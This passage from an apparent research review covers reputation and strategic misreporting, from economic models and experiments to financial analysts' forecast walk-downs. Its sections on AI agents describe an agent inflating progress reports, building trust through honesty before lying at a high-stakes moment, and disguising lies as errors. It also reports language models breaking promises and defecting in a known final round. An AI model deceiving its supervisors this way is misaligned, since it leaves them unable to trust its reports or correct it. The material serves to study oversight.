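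Reviewers can make the problem worse. Lukyanov's *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2026) extends Li's model to two experts who each report twice, with a platform that can show one expert the other's first report. A less able expert who learns that a colleague agreed may stand by a first report despite new evidence. Under Lukyanov's conditions, decisions are most accurate when the platform reveals some agreements and no disagreements. An expert who is shown nothing then has reason to suspect a disagreement, which is just enough to make revising worthwhile. The benefit is small, about three more correct decisions per thousand than under full disclosure in one example. If one kind of mistake is nine times as harmful as the other, showing the expert nothing can be even better.

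### Early exaggeration and later rigidity

Li's agents can say only "good" or "bad", so they cannot exaggerate. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who repeatedly adjusts an investment and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager exaggerates new information at first but eventually becomes unwilling to act on it.

Li's explanation is that observers judge the manager by the size of each change. An early move far from what everyone expected suggests that the manager has good information, and the manager's reputation does not yet depend on the general expectation being right. Later, a large change mainly suggests that the manager's previous choices were wrong. Admitting a mistake always hurts the manager in this model, whereas in Li's own model it can help. By the same logic, an agent's first forecast of its finishing date would be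 too far from the planned date, in either direction, and its later forecasts would change too little.

Evidence from whole careers does not clearly fit this pattern. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, cite two studies that found the opposite, with forecasters making more extreme predictions as they grew older and more established. In theory, though, experts can become more conservative in their advice as their reputation grows (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*). The incentive to defend earlier choices on one project may differ from the incentives over a career, so these studies are at best an indirect test.

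### Choosing when to commit

An agent may also be able to choose when to make a firm claim. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, an analyst can predict a future event once, at any time before it happens, or stay silent. The analyst is either an expert, who may learn the outcome at a random moment, or a quack, who never learns anything. Both types benefit from their reputation in every period, and again once the outcome is known.

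Suppose half of all analysts are experts, so each analyst starts with a reputation of 50%. Two outcomes are equally likely, and analysts have two periods in which to predict. An expert who doesn't yet know the outcome has a 30% chance of learning it in each period. The benefit of reputation rises with the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert. Smirnov and Starkov's equations then give these reputations.

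| Analyst's reputation | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After making a prediction | 47.6% | 45.4% |
| After staying silent so far | 51.1% | 54.0% |
| Once the prediction proves right | 64.5% | 62.4% |

Any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation until the outcome is known, and a later prediction lowers it further. A wrong prediction proves that the analyst is a quack. Experts speak as soon as they know the answer, but they would wait if a correct late prediction raised their reputation as much as a correct early one. Quacks sometimes guess in either period, because a guess has an even chance of being right and the reputation they would gain is worth the risk. A quack who waits has a better reputation in the meantime, which makes up for the smaller reward for being right later. In this example, quacks guess 33% of the time in the first period and, if they have not guessed yet, 38%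 of the time in the second. Later predictions are therefore more likely to be guesses and are less reliable.

An equilibrium with predictions at several dates requires a high enough reward for analysts who are very likely to be experts. If the final reward levels off as the odds that the analyst is an expert rise, any informative predictions all come at one date. Adding a later date to an equilibrium with predictions makes the predictions at every date more informative, because quacks spread their guesses over more dates. *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024) also finds that observers reward both speed and accuracy when an agent chooses when to make an irreversible investment, but that accuracy matters less for reputation as time passes.

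The analysts in Smirnov and Starkov's model can't revise their reports, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would defend an old one. It does give another reason why claims made shortly before a check may be the least reliable. An agent that must report after every session can't choose when to report, but it can often choose when to replace vague statements with a firm promise.

### A certain check may not be enough

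In all these models the truth eventually comes out. Economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that this generally isn't enough to make an agent honest, even if it reports only once and has no record to defend. As Li summarises their result, full truth-telling is impossible except under special assumptions. The reports either carry no information or convey only something coarse, such as "high" or "low".

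Suppose an agent roughly counts 19 finished modules, but agents at this stage usually have 24. The agent knows its count is unreliable, so its best guess is 22. If the supervisor takes reported counts at face value and later judges the agent by how close its count came to the truth, the agent would rather claim that it counted 22. A supervisor who expects this can work back from 22 to 19, but then the agent would rather send whichever number the supervisor will interpret as a count of 22. Precise reports therefore stop being informative. A coarse report such as "behind schedule" can remain informative because the agent can't adjust it slightly.

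Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a simple version with 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan. Each person was either a reporter or an evaluator for all 64 rounds. In each round, a ball came from one of two urns with equal probability. Each ball had a shell and a core, which could be blue or orange. In the informative urn, the two colours always matched, and in the other, the shell gave no clue to the core. The reporter learned the colour of the shell but not of the core, and had to report a blue shell truthfully but could report an orange one as blue. The evaluator saw this report and the colour of the core, then estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more the higher this estimate was, and evaluators earned more for accurate estimates.

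The researchers varied how predictable the core was. When 60% of cores were blue, a core in an orange shell had a 67% chance of being orange, and a reporter facing a trusting evaluator did best to tell the truth. When 80% were blue, a core in an orange shell still had a 57% chance of being blue, so a reporter who wanted to look well informed did better to say "blue".

Reporters chose before each draw whether they would report an orange shell truthfully. In the second half of the rounds under each condition, they chose to do so 49% of the time when six cores in ten were blue and 37% of the time when eight in ten were. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but lying was widespread even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. About 41% of reporters lied most of the time in both conditions, while 30% told the truth in both.

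The evaluators partly misread the reports. When a reporter said "blue" and the core was orange, evaluators put the probability of the informative urn at 35% on average in the six-in-ten condition and 30% in the eight-in-ten condition. Given how often reporters actually lied, the right answers were about 40% and 44%. Evaluators judged wrong reports more harshly in the eight-in-ten condition, where lying was more common and a wrong report revealed less about the reporter's information. This reduced the benefit of lying there, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

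In a further treatment, 47 people reported to computerised evaluators that assumed every report was truthful. The share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points in the six-in-ten condition and did not change significantly in the eight-in-ten condition. Another 48 people reported to computerised evaluators that started with no firm assumption and learned from the reports they received, and these people behaved as reporters did with human evaluators. The results suggest that a reporter who wants to look well informed will be more honest with an evaluator who trusts the reports, provided the honest answer is likely to turn out right.

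In this experiment, a check immediately followed every report, yet reporters still planned to lie more than half the time. But each round had only one report, so Meloso and colleagues did not test whether people defend their earlier reports.

### Misreports close to the check

When one agent in four is smart, Li's model predicts that nobody misreports in the first report, but about 11% of all agents contradict their own better evidence in the second, just before the truth is known. The share of correct reports still rises from 57.5% to 66.6% because the evidence has improved. It would have reached 68.8% if everyone had been truthful. The reports become more accurate but less honest, and a study that compared them only with the truth would show only the improvement.

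In its simplest form, the inequality for inflated reports implies the opposite, because a distant check makes misreporting worthwhile and a near one deters it. In Li's result, the agent misreports to defend an earlier report, so the incentive arises only after the first report, and delay plays no part. The two incentives can combine. An agent might overstate its progress early, while the check is far off, and then find that correcting the figure would expose the earlier report. It would then have a reason not to admit a shortfall besides its supervisor's dislike of bad news.

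Among AI agents, such a distortion would show up as a failure to revise. An agent that promised after session three to finish on time would repeat the promise after session four, even though its own test results now pointed to a delay. Financial analysts' forecasts also tend to change slowly. But slow revision alone is weak evidence of distortion, since the student teams in the warehouse simulation who cut their forecasts late seem to have believed in them until then. To count as distortion, the repeated report has to conflict with what the agent has learned since the first one.

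An agent that defends its record should also hold on to early pessimism. If it first predicted a late finish and then found the work going well, it would be slow to report the improvement. An agent that misreports because good news is rewarded would correct that forecast at once.

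## Reputation for honesty: how trust is built and then exploited

An agent that defends its early reports wants to look competent, but a more dangerous agent wants its supervisor to act on false information. The supervisor will do that only if the agent has a record of telling the truth, so the agent may report honestly for a long time just to build trust it can later exploit.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a situation in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by its actions. Someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when exploiting that credibility benefits them.

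### Waiting for a larger stake

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) built a game of this type in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, and the following example uses its payoffs. Suppose the supervisor of the 40-module conversion asks the agent whether the login modules are ready to go live, and later asks the same about the payment modules. Each time, the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and a check after the supervisor's decision shows whether the agent told the truth. An agent that shares the supervisor's aims always tells the truth, while an opposed agent gains whatever the supervisor loses.

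The supervisor relies on each answer in proportion to how likely it thinks the answer is to be true. If it gives a false answer a 0.8 probability of being true, it loses 0.8² = 0.64 of the stake. Once a lie has revealed that the agent is opposed to the supervisor, the supervisor gives the agent's next answer a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.5² = 0.25 of the stake, whatever the agent says.

Suppose the first question has a stake of 1 and the second a stake of 5, and the supervisor is 80% sure that the agent shares their aims. If opposed agents always tell the truth on the first question, the supervisor fully believes the first answer. An opposed agent that lied on the first question would gain 1 from it and 1.25 from the second, or 2.25 in total. If it tells the truth first and lies second, it gains nothing from the first question and 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 from the second, so it waits to lie.

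The equilibrium changes with the second stake and the supervisor's initial trust.

| Initial belief that the agent shares the supervisor's aims | Second stake | Opposed agents that lie in the first answer | Belief after a true first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 1 | 83% | 96% |
| 80% | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 50% | 5 | 37% | 61% |

With initial trust at 80%, every opposed agent waits if the second stake is above about 2.6. With initial trust at 50%, they can't all wait, because the supervisor would then treat the second answer as uninformative and an opposed agent would gain nothing by waiting.

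A true answer is strong evidence of honesty when nothing important follows it. It is much weaker evidence when a large stake follows, and in the third row it is no evidence at all, because both types of agent tell the truth. A clean record on small tasks is therefore the weakest evidence of honesty when the agent could expect a much larger task later.

### People who lie at the right moment

Ettinger and Jehiel tested their game in Paris between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, mostly undergraduates. Each sender sent 20 messages to the same receiver, who learned after each decision whether the message had been true. The fifth message counted five times as much as any other. Machines that always told the truth made up 20% of the senders. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong. The software made these people lie in about half of their messages but let them choose which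 ones.

In equilibrium, human senders should spread their first lies over the first five messages.

| Message | Belief that the sender is a machine, if it has not lied | Chance that a human sender with a clean record lies now | Receiver's doubt about the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 65% | 100% | 35% |

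By this calculation, about 14% of human senders should tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth message. In the standard version of the experiment, 28% did. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five messages, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier, although all these strategies should earn the same in equilibrium.

The tactic worked because receivers didn't become more suspicious when the stake rose. Among senders who had sent four true messages, slightly more were about to lie than were machines, so the fifth message was false about 53% of the time. Receivers acted as if the chance of a lie was only about 29%, almost the same as for the fourth message.

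Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to a simple mistake. Receivers knew that human senders lied half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that every message from a human had a 50% chance of being a lie. On that assumption, four true messages raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20% to 80% and leave only a 10% chance that the fifth is a lie. The experimental data fit a population in which three quarters of participants reason this way and one quarter reason strategically. A supervisor who knows only an agent's average rate of false reports could make the same mistake.

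Experience with this tactic helped receivers guard against it. In the last two of five games, 30% of receivers who had met it before grew more cautious at the fifth message after trusting the sender more and more until then, compared with 3% of those who had never met it. When the experimenters told receivers what human senders earned, the tactic lost its clear advantage after the first two games.

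Because the main experiment forced senders to lie, it measures when people lie rather than whether they want to. But Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in the working-paper version of *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, report that senders behaved much the same when they could choose how often to lie, and that nearly all of them lied at least once.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

In this game, one false message proves that the sender is opposed. But real reports are sometimes wrong because the agent was mistaken, and *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to cover that case. It studies insiders who can profit by making misleading announcements about assets. Because an insider's information is imperfect, the public can't tell a lie from an honest error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever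 being fully found out.

Suppose an agent's own evidence is right 90% of the time. An honest agent is then wrong in 10% of its reports. An opposed agent that reports the opposite of its evidence a quarter of the time is wrong in 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of them. If the supervisor starts out 80% sure that the agent is honest, one wrong report lowers this to 57%, and five correct reports in a row would more than restore it. The supervisor's trust in the opposed agent still tends to decline, but it typically takes about nine reports to fall to 50%, by which time the agent has lied about twice.

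This calculation assumes a fixed rate of lying, but a clever agent would save its lies for reports that matter. It would also prefer lies that look like errors. In an experiment on financial reporting, the economist Marie Claire Villeval and a colleague found that reputation led people to replace detectable lies with deniable ones.

An AI agent that reports 24 modules instead of 19 can much less plausibly claim an honest mistake if, according to its log, it had just read a list of five failures. Checking the log can then reveal nearly as much as a check in Ettinger and Jehiel's game. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restricting insiders' trading may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. A supervisor could similarly limit what an agent can gain from a false report.

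### The next check and the end of the relationship

For an agent that builds trust, the time until the next check and the time until its dealings with the supervisor end can have opposite effects on honesty. Lying can be safer when the next check is far off, but the agent has more to lose from being caught if it still has a long time left with the supervisor. The two are easy to confuse in the five-session conversion with a single audit, because the audit and the end of the dealings both come at the fifth report.

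Suppose the supervisor checks every report immediately and catches an inflated one 60% of the time. The only penalty is that the supervisor stops trusting the agent. The agent gains 1 from inflating a report and 1 from each later report it reaches with its reputation intact.

| Report | Distance to the check | Reports still to come | Expected loss from inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
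| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now does better by inflating the last two reports, even though the check is as close as it can be. In the earlier example, with a fixed penalty of 5 and one final audit, only the first report was worth inflating. The fixed penalty still hurt the agent at the end of the task, but a loss of trust does not hurt it once no work remains.

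If the relationship instead has an 80% chance of continuing after each report, the agent always expects four more reports. Its expected loss from inflating stays at 2.4 because it never reaches a report it knows is the last. The value of future trust can fall for other reasons. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) model an agent whose reputation is worth more at some times than at others, and note that it is tempted to give up its reputation when the stakes are low enough. This fits with Sobel's idea of cashing in on trust if one separates the current stake, which tempts the agent to lie, from future stakes, which give it a reason to stay honest.

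A known end can also undermine honesty well before the last report. If the supervisor expects a lie at the end, the agent has no trust to protect in the report before it, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier report. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's motives can restore the value of a reputation even when the number of rounds is fixed. A supervisor who thinks the agent may be honest has a reason to keep trusting it, so even an agent whose goals conflict with the supervisor's has a reason to report honestly for a while.

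People do not always respond to the end of a game as this theory predicts. In one version of Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, the game stopped after the crucial fifth message. In equilibrium, this should not have affected the first five messages, but the share of human senders who told the truth four times and then lied fell to 5%. The senders appear to have chosen almost at random between truth and lies in each message, so the drop does not reflect greater honesty. Purely random choice would produce the pattern about 3% of the time. Ettinger and Jehiel say neither of their theories explains this result.

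### Language models that make promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) in a similar situation. In the main comparison, five copies of one model played each of six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then chose its action. The agents then saw everyone's announcements, actions and earnings, and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which carried over into their next private plans.

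In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do, but all five would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. An agent breaks its promise when it announces one dish and orders another.

| Game and model | Promises broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
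|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a bill, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Sharing a bill, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% | 28% | 21% |
| Paying into a common pool, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 1% | 5% |
| Volunteering for a costly task, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 19% | 33% | 33% |
| Average of all 18 combinations of game and model | 70% | 50% | 46% | 44% |

The rate of broken promises did not generally rise in the last round. From the ninth round to the tenth, it rose in four of the 18 combinations, by at most four percentage points, fell in twelve, and stayed the same in two. But the printed instructions don't include the number of rounds, so the models had no information about which round was the last. The study therefore can't show how models behave when they are told that the relationship is about to end.

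It does show that an immediate, certain check often isn't enough. Every agent saw every broken promise right after the round, yet GPT-5.2 still broke nearly all its promises in the bill-sharing game, and its private plans usually described the lie in advance. The only penalty was lower trust. Since the expensive dish was always the better choice, being trusted earned an agent more only if it changed what the others ordered.

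The models generally didn't build up trust and then exploit it. Most commonly, they went from breaking many promises to breaking fewer. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where one player has to give up a small reward to spare everyone a large loss. It broke more promises after seeing others volunteer, but it had planned only 4.5% of these breaches in advance, which doesn't suggest long-term deception.

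Some broken promises were also harmless. Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited everyone. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, all of them kept ordering expensive dishes but soon began to announce this honestly. Trust rose, but their earnings stayed exactly the same.

A model may break a promise without considering that it is doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, finds that most models' written reasoning shows no recognition that they are breaking their word. These studies also concern promises about future actions, whereas a progress report describes work already done. A sincere change of mind can explain a broken promise, but not a report that misstates how many modules the agent had finished.

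### When models know which round is the last

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the cooperator earns 0. The players see each other's moves after every round, so verification stays equally near while the end of the game approaches.

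Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Its written reasoning also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time at the start and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

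Gemini 3 Pro behaved as one would expect of an agent that cooperates only while its reputation is useful, though Affonso's games measure cooperation rather than honesty. A supervisor who tested the model for nine rounds would have had no direct evidence of what it would do in the tenth.

Other models seem to notice the length of a game without working out what it implies for the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed more tokens to a shared effort when the game had no fixed end. But when told which round was the last, it contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model mentioned that the game had a 75% chance of ending after any round, but still chose to cooperate because doing so might build trust if the game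 continued.

Researchers can misread such results if they forget what the models were told. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models kept cooperating through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The study's first version compared this with the prediction for players who know when the game will end. A later version withdrew the comparison because the prompt included the current round number but not the total number of rounds.

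### Reputation when the next session is a fresh copy

In the economic models, the party that lies is also the one that later loses trust. But an AI agent's next session may begin with a fresh copy of the model that remembers nothing of the previous session. The agent's reputation can survive this because it consists of the supervisor's beliefs and records. However, it restrains the agent only if the supervisor connects the new session to the old one and the agent in the current session gives some weight to how the supervisor will treat later sessions.

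Within a long task, the supervisor can make that connection by keeping one record for the project and showing it to each new session. The agents in Shi and colleagues' study carried forward their opinions of the other players, but their instructions didn't tell them how much the other players trusted them. An agent probably needs to see its reputation in order to protect it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive resource game in which agents could see how well their neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions. This memory helped reduce the depletion of the shared resource, so records held outside an agent can affect behaviour. Less depletion doesn't show that the agents became more truthful, however, and agents in the study lied even without permission.

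A supervisor can also keep a record of how honest each model version has been. Copies of the same version with similar instructions are likely to behave similarly, so a lie in one session is evidence about the others. Checking a session's last report is therefore useful even if the copy that wrote it has nothing left to lose, because other copies will go on reporting. But the record won't deter a copy that cares only about the outcome of its own session. Reputation would deter it only if it also cared how later copies are treated. Otherwise, training would have to shape what it reports.

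Pooling evidence from many copies of an agent doesn't show whether they will be honest when the stakes are large. If every copy reports truthfully on small tasks but lies on an important one, thousands of clean records from small tasks won't reveal the dishonesty. The supervisor needs to check tasks with similarly large stakes, or tasks that the agent can't distinguish from important ones.

An agent's reputation may also be a poor guide to how its next version will behave. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. If honesty in progress reports can shift as much, a supervisor who changes versions halfway through a task should trust the new agent little more than one with no track record, even if it inherits the old one's name, notes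 and unfinished modules.

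## How analysts revise forecasts as the earnings announcement approaches

Financial analysts at brokerages and investment banks publish repeated forecasts of a company's profit per share before the company announces its actual earnings, which can then be used to check the forecasts. Everyone knows roughly when the announcement will come, and no forecast can prevent it. Databases of dated forecasts go back to the early 1980s, so researchers can compare an analyst's forecasts from many months before an announcement with the same analyst's forecasts from just before it. The stakes are also higher than in laboratory experiments on delay, because analysts can lose their jobs.

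Researchers call a forecast optimistic if it turns out higher than actual earnings and pessimistic if it turns out lower, regardless of what the analyst believed. Several studies also count an exactly correct forecast as pessimistic, because a company that matches its forecast hasn't disappointed investors.

### From too high to slightly too low

Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share. Analysts first forecast $1.10, then $1.03 and finally $0.99. Their error shrinks from ten cents to one, but their forecasts go from too high to too low. This pattern is called the walk-down. Investors who look only at the last forecast will see a company that beat expectations by a cent, although it earned ten cents less than analysts first predicted.

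Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, studied analysts' forecasts for US-listed companies from 1984 to 2001. They took the median forecast for each company in each 30-day block before its annual announcement, subtracted it from actual earnings and divided the result by the share price. In all five periods they compared, the typical forecast started too high and came down as the announcement approached. In 1984–88 and 1989–91, it never fell below actual earnings. In 1992–94, it fell below them about two months before the announcement, and from 1995 about three months before. After 1992, the median error in the last month was one cent.

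Quarterly forecasts changed in the same way. The pattern also held when the researchers followed only companies that existed throughout the period and when they used average rather than median errors.

Typical forecasts made one month before the earnings announcement were pessimistic in 1996 but not in 1985. Nearness to the announcement therefore can't explain the shift to pessimism by itself.

### Who benefits from a low final forecast

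Managers benefit when analysts' forecasts are low enough for the company to beat. Richardson and colleagues cite research showing that a share price falls more when a company misses the forecast than it rises when the company beats it by the same amount. Investors also reward companies for beating the latest forecast, even if analysts lowered it late in the quarter. The reward is most valuable to managers who are about to sell shares.

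Several changes made such sales more common just after announcements. The average value of stock options granted to chief executives grew by more than 680% between 1980 and 1994, while their salaries and bonuses grew by 97%. After a 1988 law on insider trading, many companies banned their managers from trading in the weeks before an announcement. In 1991, regulators removed a rule that had effectively made managers hold shares for six months after exercising an option.

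Managers can influence forecasts because analysts depend on them for information. They can hint that a forecast is too high or ignore phone calls from analysts who displease them. Richardson and colleagues could not observe these conversations, so they tested whether low final forecasts were more common when managers had more to gain. They divided 53,653 company-quarters by whether insiders (directors and officers) were net sellers of the company's shares in the 20 trading days after the announcement.

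| | Insiders not net sellers | Insiders net sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecast at or below actual earnings | 54% | 66% |
| Forecast switched from too high to at or below actual earnings, among quarters that began with one too high | 21% | 27% |

The first row has an obvious alternative explanation. A company may have an unexpectedly good quarter and beat its forecast honestly, and its managers may decide to sell shares after the price rises. The second row is harder to explain this way because it includes only quarters in which the company earned less than analysts had initially predicted, so any good news was good only compared with the lowered forecast.

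Companies with selling insiders were also larger, faster-growing and more often profitable, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for these characteristics. Companies about to issue new shares showed a similar pattern. The evidence is still correlational, and the difference of six percentage points is modest.

Switches occurred in only 10% to 13% of all quarters, less often than the first row might suggest, because only about 47% of quarters began with a forecast that was too high. Switches produced at most about a fifth of the final forecasts that companies met or beat, and the rest were already low enough when the quarter began. Analysts had probably lowered some forecasts before then, since more than 70% were too high at the start of the financial year.

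### What analysts get in return

A low final forecast helps managers, but an analyst needs a reason to provide it. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, proposed that analysts receive private information in exchange. They studied forecasts from 1983 to mid-2000, before a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, prohibited companies from giving important information to selected analysts.

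Researchers compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings. In 26% of cases, the first forecast was too high and the last was not. On a scale from 0 (least accurate) to 100 (most accurate), these analysts' final forecasts scored 6.5 points higher than those of other analysts covering the same company. If 21 analysts cover a company, that is a little more than one place in the ranking.

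Analysts whose forecasts moved from too low to too high did not do as well, even though their forecasts also crossed the true figure and so must at some point have been close to it. Crossing alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The advantage was also greater where insiders sold heavily and where analysts disagreed more about earnings, which is where private information should be most valuable.

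Analysts who walked down their forecasts more often were also more likely to keep their jobs. In an average year, 15% of analysts moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the database. After accounting for current accuracy, the risk of either was about one percentage point lower for an analyst who walked down forecasts for an additional 25% of the companies they covered. Ke and Yu treat these departures as firings, though some of the analysts may have left for better jobs.

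The results were no stronger at investment banks than at brokerages with no investment banking business, so the wish to win banking clients can't fully explain them. Ke and Yu assume that managers can trust an analyst to publish a low final forecast after receiving the information. If so, the analyst has to maintain a reputation for accuracy with investors and a reputation for cooperation with managers.

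Good relations with managers seem to help in the job market too. *It's Showtime* (2015) studied analysts whose brokerages had closed. Those who had often been among the first to ask questions on companies' earnings calls found new jobs faster and more successfully. Being called on early partly reflected skill, but also connections to management, and these analysts showed more strategic distortion between their earnings forecasts and their recommendations. Brokerages valued both the skill and the connections, but buy-side employers, such as investment funds, didn't seem to value connections to a particular company's management.

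Investors can also use a low forecast if it is low by a predictable amount. An analyst who is always three cents too low has a larger error than one who is equally likely to be two cents too high or too low, but a client can correct the first analyst's forecast exactly by adding three cents. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* finds that consistent analysts are less likely to be demoted, and that analysts deliberately forecast low to become more consistent, even when this makes them less accurate. The benefits of consistency are greater where institutional investors are more prominent.

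### Most individual analysts do not walk down

The median forecast can fall even if some analysts' forecasts do not move from above actual earnings to below. In *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022) sorted 182,712 pairs of first and last annual forecasts from 2002 to 2017 into much the same four paths that Ke and Yu had used for the earlier period.

| First forecast and last forecast | Ke and Yu, 1983–2000 | Jensen and colleagues, 2002–2017 |
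|---|---|---|
| Too high, then low | 26.0% | 23.6% |
| Too high both times | 34.3% | 24.5% |
| Low both times | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| Low, then too high | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| All first forecasts that were too high | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| All last forecasts that were too high | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Jensen and colleagues conclude that the walk-down is not pervasive, noting that it accounts for less than the 25% of forecasts expected if all four paths were equally likely. Equal shares are a poor benchmark, because a forecast that starts on one side of the truth will often stay there. Comparing the two kinds of crossing is more informative. In their data, 49% of forecasts that started too high ended low, while 24% of those that started low ended too high. In the earlier period, the figures were 43% and 23%. Downward crossings were thus about twice as likely as upward ones in both periods.

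Their other results are stronger evidence against a deliberate strategy. An analyst who wanted to give managers a beatable target would try to end just below the true figure. But most forecasts that began too high were about as likely to end slightly too high as slightly too low, and only those that began closest to the true figure were somewhat more likely to end slightly low. Forecasts that began low were much more likely to end slightly low than slightly high.

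Particular analysts did not specialise in walking down, either. Only 10 of 4,459 analysts did it every time. Of the walk-downs in a given year, 27.8% followed one by the same analyst for the same company the year before, barely more than the overall rate. Walk-downs were slightly less common in years when managers gave public earnings guidance (22.9%) than in other years (24.1%), but analysts were more likely to start low in years with guidance.

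Managers may still get low final forecasts if analysts have become pessimistic earlier. Richardson and colleagues noticed that forecasts reached beatable levels sooner as the 1990s went on. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) has more recent data that fit this idea. It covers 16,687 pairs of forecasts by analysts who predicted both earnings and capital spending between 2007 and 2025. Its averages imply that earnings forecasts made about two years ahead were too high by 0.66% of the share price, but those made a year later by only 0.03%. On a $50 share, that is a drop from 33 cents to less than two. A study that begins with the later forecast would miss almost all of this decline. But the decline could also be honest learning, since the later forecasts were close to actual earnings on average.

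### Reacting too little or too much to news

Bias can also arise from how analysts respond to news. If a company reports good news worth ten cents a share and the analyst raises the forecast by only six, the analyst underreacts. *Horizon-Dependent Underreaction in Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Raedy, Shane and Yang, 2006) found that analysts underreact to earnings surprises and to other information about earnings, and underreact more when the announcement is further away.

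They attribute this to analysts protecting their reputations. *Financial Analysts' Underreaction and Reputation-Building Incentives*, a thesis on the same idea, describes an uneven penalty for errors of the same size. An analyst who raises a forecast and then has to lower it looks mistaken, while one who has to raise it again looks cautious.

A simple calculation shows why distance from the announcement would matter. Suppose the analyst's best estimate is that news will add ten cents to earnings, and the uncertainty around this estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that each cent by which the forecast is too high hurts the analyst twice as much as each cent by which it is too low. The analyst then does best to choose a forecast with a one-in-three chance of being too high, which means raising it by 10 − 0.43σ cents. The analyst would raise the forecast by 7.8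 cents close to the announcement, if σ is 5 cents, but by only 3.5 cents far from it, if σ is 15 cents.

This incentive differs from the one that leads agents to defend their earlier reports. The analyst here revises the forecast in the right direction, but by too little. This caution leaves the forecast too high after bad news, which may look like concealment, and too low after good news. Caution alone therefore doesn't make early forecasts optimistic on average.

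Banerjee and colleagues also find underreaction in earnings forecasts, but only at shorter horizons. They estimated how well an analyst's latest revision predicts the remaining forecast error. A coefficient of 0.05 means that when an analyst raises a forecast by a dollar, actual earnings tend to exceed the new forecast by five cents, so the analyst has underreacted. A negative coefficient indicates overreaction.

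| Individual analysts' forecasts | One or two years ahead | Three or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +0.042 | −0.110 |
| Capital spending | −0.069 | −0.105 |

Raedy and colleagues found that analysts underreact more when the announcement is further away, while Banerjee and colleagues found that they underreact less and eventually overreact. The two studies used different measures and periods, so their results may not strictly contradict each other, but they do show that distance doesn't always make forecasters more cautious. The newer result for distant earnings forecasts is also less certain, because it is significant only at the 10% level. Revisions also predict very little of the remaining error, explaining less than 1% of its variation in the matched sample of one-year forecasts.

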